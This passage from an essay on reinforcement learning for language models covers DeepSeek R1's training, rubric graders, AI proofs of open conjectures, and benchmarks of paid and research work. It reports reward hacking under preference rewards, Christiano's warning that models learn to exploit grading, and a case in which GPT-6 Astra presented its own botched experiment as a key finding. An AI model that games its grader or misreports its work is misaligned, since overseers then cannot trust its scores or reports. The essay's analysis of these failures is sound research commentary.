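2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with rules that scored accuracy, format and how consistently the model kept to one language.
3. It sampled solutions from the resulting model, kept the best, added examples of writing and other general tasks, and fine-tuned on the mixture of about 800,000 examples.
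4. It ran reinforcement learning on all kinds of request. Rules still scored the reasoning tasks, and reward models trained on preferences scored the rest for helpfulness and harmlessness.

A reward model with reference answers appears only in the third stage, where an earlier DeepSeek model filtered some of the sampled solutions by comparing them with the correct answers. This use is safer because a wrong solution that gets past the filter adds only one bad example to the 800,000, while in reinforcement learning the policy can exploit the same weakness at every step.

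The fourth stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 because longer training on them led to reward hacking. R1-Zero, by contrast, had trained with rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, DeepSeek used human annotation to create examples for the model to imitate and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. It called scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open problem.

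*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later models, argues that preference rewards became feasible only because earlier training stages had already made the model's reasoning solid. That is plausible, but one successful training run can't show that the order was necessary. DeepSeek also stopped R1's training with the reward model early to avoid a failure, so the run doesn't show how much a more robust reward model could have improved performance on general tasks.

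### Graders for general tasks since R1

Later open models rely more on language models as graders. The last stage of Qwen3's reinforcement learning covers more than 20 kinds of task. *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes three sources of reward for this stage: rules, a language model that compares the response with a reference answer, and a reward model that is trained on preferences and needs no reference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct makes the comparisons. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, it accepted two-thirds of the empty responses. Alibaba's prompt may have prevented this, since the error rate depends heavily on the prompt.

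Two other reports from 2025 describe grading with rubrics. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek still uses rules to grade reasoning tasks, but for general tasks a language model grades responses using a separate rubric for each prompt. In *Kimi K2*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI has the model compare pairs of its own responses using rubrics. To keep the model's judgment from drifting, Moonshot continues to train it as a grader on tasks whose answers a program can check. This assumes that skill in grading checkable answers carries over to essays and advice.

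*Open Rubric System* (2026) develops the idea further with a grader that compares two responses, works out how they differ, and judges the differences by written principles that people can inspect and edit. Simple programs check whatever has a definite answer. On four benchmarks of agreement with human preferences, the system averaged 89.4, which is 5.1 points above the best open reward model that outputs only a number. But the audits of reward models showed that such agreement predicts poorly how reliable a grader will remain during training. The paper lists protection against prompt injection and monitoring for rubric drift during training as future work. It also leaves open whether rubrics can produce the sudden gains in reasoning that developers have seen on checkable tasks.

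Developers of closed models disclose less about training. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions "targeted training for professional environments" and says that the model learned to put only relevant context into its documents. This could describe reinforcement learning with rubrics, imitation of professionals' work, or both. Better slides from GPT-6 Astra are therefore evidence that some kind of training works on tasks without a single correct answer, but they don't show that reinforcement learning with rubrics does.

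### Long-open problems proved with AI

In July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt thought an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Such a proof existed sixteen months later. Litt's comment, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), listed unclear rewards and long-term planning among the likely obstacles to good mathematical research by AI.

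Other famous problems had been solved in the weeks before. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as exactly solving a large class of notoriously difficult problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Later that month, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

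These proofs are the strongest evidence against a fixed ceiling. Nobody had a solution to any of these problems, so the models can't have learned the proofs by imitation. This suggests that reinforcement learning does more than help models repeat arguments people had already written down. But the proofs don't settle the narrower dispute over pass@k, because that would require sampling the starting models on the same conjectures.

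Long search on a single problem is one alternative explanation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize each. Suppose a model can prove a theorem once in 100,000 attempts. Without further training, it has a 95% chance of success if it makes 300,000 attempts and an exact checker identifies any valid proof. A laboratory can make that many attempts at a famous problem, but not at every query in a training set.

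Repeating complete attempts would not be enough to find a long proof. If a proof takes 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 2 × 10²² tries. If the proof instead divides into 100 lemmas (intermediate results) of ten steps each, and a checker can test each lemma separately, each lemma takes 1.7 attempts on average and the whole proof takes about 170 lemma attempts. The checker identifies which parts are already correct while the model is in use, as a process reward does during training. It can't identify which lemmas are worth proving, so the model or a person still has to supply the plan.

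The Lean proof checker seems to have played different roles in different proofs. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on October 18 and formalized it in Lean the next day, so Lean seems to have confirmed an existing proof. The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, so it is more likely that checking guided the work along the way. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). It is unclear from either case whether the developers had also used Lean to grade rollouts during training.

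People contributed as well. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the Riemann proof, says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). People had also chosen the problems and stated them precisely, in this case 167 years earlier. A list of solved problems leaves out failed attempts, so it can't be used to estimate how often these systems succeed on open problems.

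Training must still account for much of the change, since search and checkers were available to weaker models too. Patel describes steady progress in which models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve school competition problems in 2024. They reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, solved some lesser-known open problems early in 2026, and solved the Millennium Prize problem that autumn. The theory of implicit curricula predicts that progress will pass from easy problems to hard ones when there are problems at almost every level in between, as there are in mathematics. The history fits that theory, though larger starting models and more computation per question could have produced the same progress.

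Training that only makes familiar steps more reliable could also greatly improve a model's performance on long proofs, because small gains at each step compound. A model may therefore learn no new kind of step and still start to prove theorems that it would almost never have proved before. This makes the narrow and the hopeful findings about reinforcement learning easier to reconcile.

### Paid work without an automatic check

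Freelance projects are a useful contrast because no program can decide whether an architectural drawing or a video is good enough. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real paid projects in fields such as design, architecture, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

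| System | Reported | Projects done at least as well as the professional |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at the index's release | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The best system scores 41.3%, so it still falls short on most projects, but the rise from 2.5% in 13 months is evidence against the idea that training stops working once rules can no longer grade the answers. It is unclear how much of the rise comes from training. The Center for AI Safety ran the three models in the middle of the table with better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a project in steps. Some of the early failures also had little to do with taste or judgment. According to a reader's comment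 on an Epoch AI post, 35.7% of the failures at release involved incomplete or malformed files. A system can fix many of those by learning to finish and check its work, much as some trained models gained on mathematics benchmarks by finishing their answers within the token limit.

A professional has already completed each of these projects, so an evaluator can compare the new work with a finished example soon after delivery. Evaluators can't check a research direction or a company strategy this way. The index therefore shows progress on work that takes a lot of effort to grade, but it provides little evidence about work whose quality nobody can judge for years.

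Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own work, some of which depends on judgment. The tasks include analysing data, designing graphics and planning research projects, and people grade the results by the standard they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Both did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

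One failure shows why work that scores 65% can still be unusable. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A study with this flaw can still meet many criteria for a good experiment, such as working code and a clear write-up, but its conclusion is wrong. Hong and colleagues note that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

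*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a model that grades its own rollouts.

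If the two rounds used comparable tasks and grading, the best Claude score rose by 17 points in about three weeks. A rise of this size can greatly multiply the share of attempts that meet every criterion. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one independently, raising its success rate per criterion from 65% to 82% raises the share of attempts that meet all ten from 1.3% to 14%. Real criteria are not independent, and the last few are probably the hardest, so the November models may be further from finished work than this suggests. Epoch has already handed basic chart-making over to AI, and Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

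### Cheap attempts, lower curves and gamed grades

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel argued that "grindability" matters as much as verifiability. A task is grindable if a model can attempt it many times using few resources. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had similarly written, in a post reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), that a model can practise a task if someone can reset the task, run many attempts and reward the results.

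This explains some cases that checkability alone does not. A new company's success or failure is clear, but a model can't found the same company 10,000 times, though it can forecast the same past election any number of times. By contrast, someone who invents a new field of mathematics may never learn whether it was worth inventing. Patel titles one part of an interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, "The verification loop on conceptual breakthroughs can be a century long".

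Checkable answers and easy practice do not fully determine how good a model becomes. Mathematics and software offer both. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The developer's choice of what to train on evidently matters too.

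The philosopher Toby Ord argued in June 2026 that hard-to-check skills follow a lower curve than easy-to-check ones. In a later essay on mathematics, which Patel quotes, Ord accepts that AI systems are starting to automate proof but sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up important new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both can be right, because proving a conjecture and posing a good one are different skills, and only proofs can be graded exactly.

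The Remote Labor Index fits Ord's description of a lower curve, but a lower curve can still rise quickly. Existing scores don't show whether the curve lags by a year or two or will level off well below human performance. The answer may differ between skills, since the best model of August 2026 barely beat chance on *TASTE* while scores on freelance work were already rising fast.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) doubted that training on verifiable outcomes made sense if human-like learners were close. Whole companies were building practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel, and a human-like learner would not need those environments. Earlier in 2026, Patel would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but by November Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers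 within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The new forecast relies on AI research producing better learning methods, not on graders starting to work on tasks with an implicit signal. Patel considers AI research unusually checkable because a developer mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe makes a model better or cheaper, and can find out by experiment without deep theory. AI could therefore find better learning methods by trying a great many ideas, and those methods might then learn what current ones can't. Patel also cites the evaluation organisation METR, which concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

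Cindy Wu objected on X that someone has to define a metric before an AI can improve it, and that most of the work is finding one a model can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that good measures of general ability already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel adds that advances in learning methods tend to spread beyond the tasks they were first developed for. Researchers built the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code.

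The reply is strongest for measures like text prediction, which developers have long used to guide training. It is weaker on the last step, because better prediction has not yet given models dependable judgment about research. Patel concedes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". Other forecasters who accept the same facts expect slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

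Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the use of human feedback to train language models, is more worried about what models learn when training appears to succeed. In the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, he warned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading, Forbes Australia reported that month. The introduction to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) says he thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

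On this view, a rising score on hard-to-check work is ambiguous, because a more capable model is better both at the work and at finding what the grader overlooks. The Remote Labor Index reduces this problem somewhat, because its human evaluators compare each result with a professional's and are harder to fool than an automated grader that the model was trained against. But they judge the work as delivered, so a building plan that looks right but causes trouble during construction would still count as a success.
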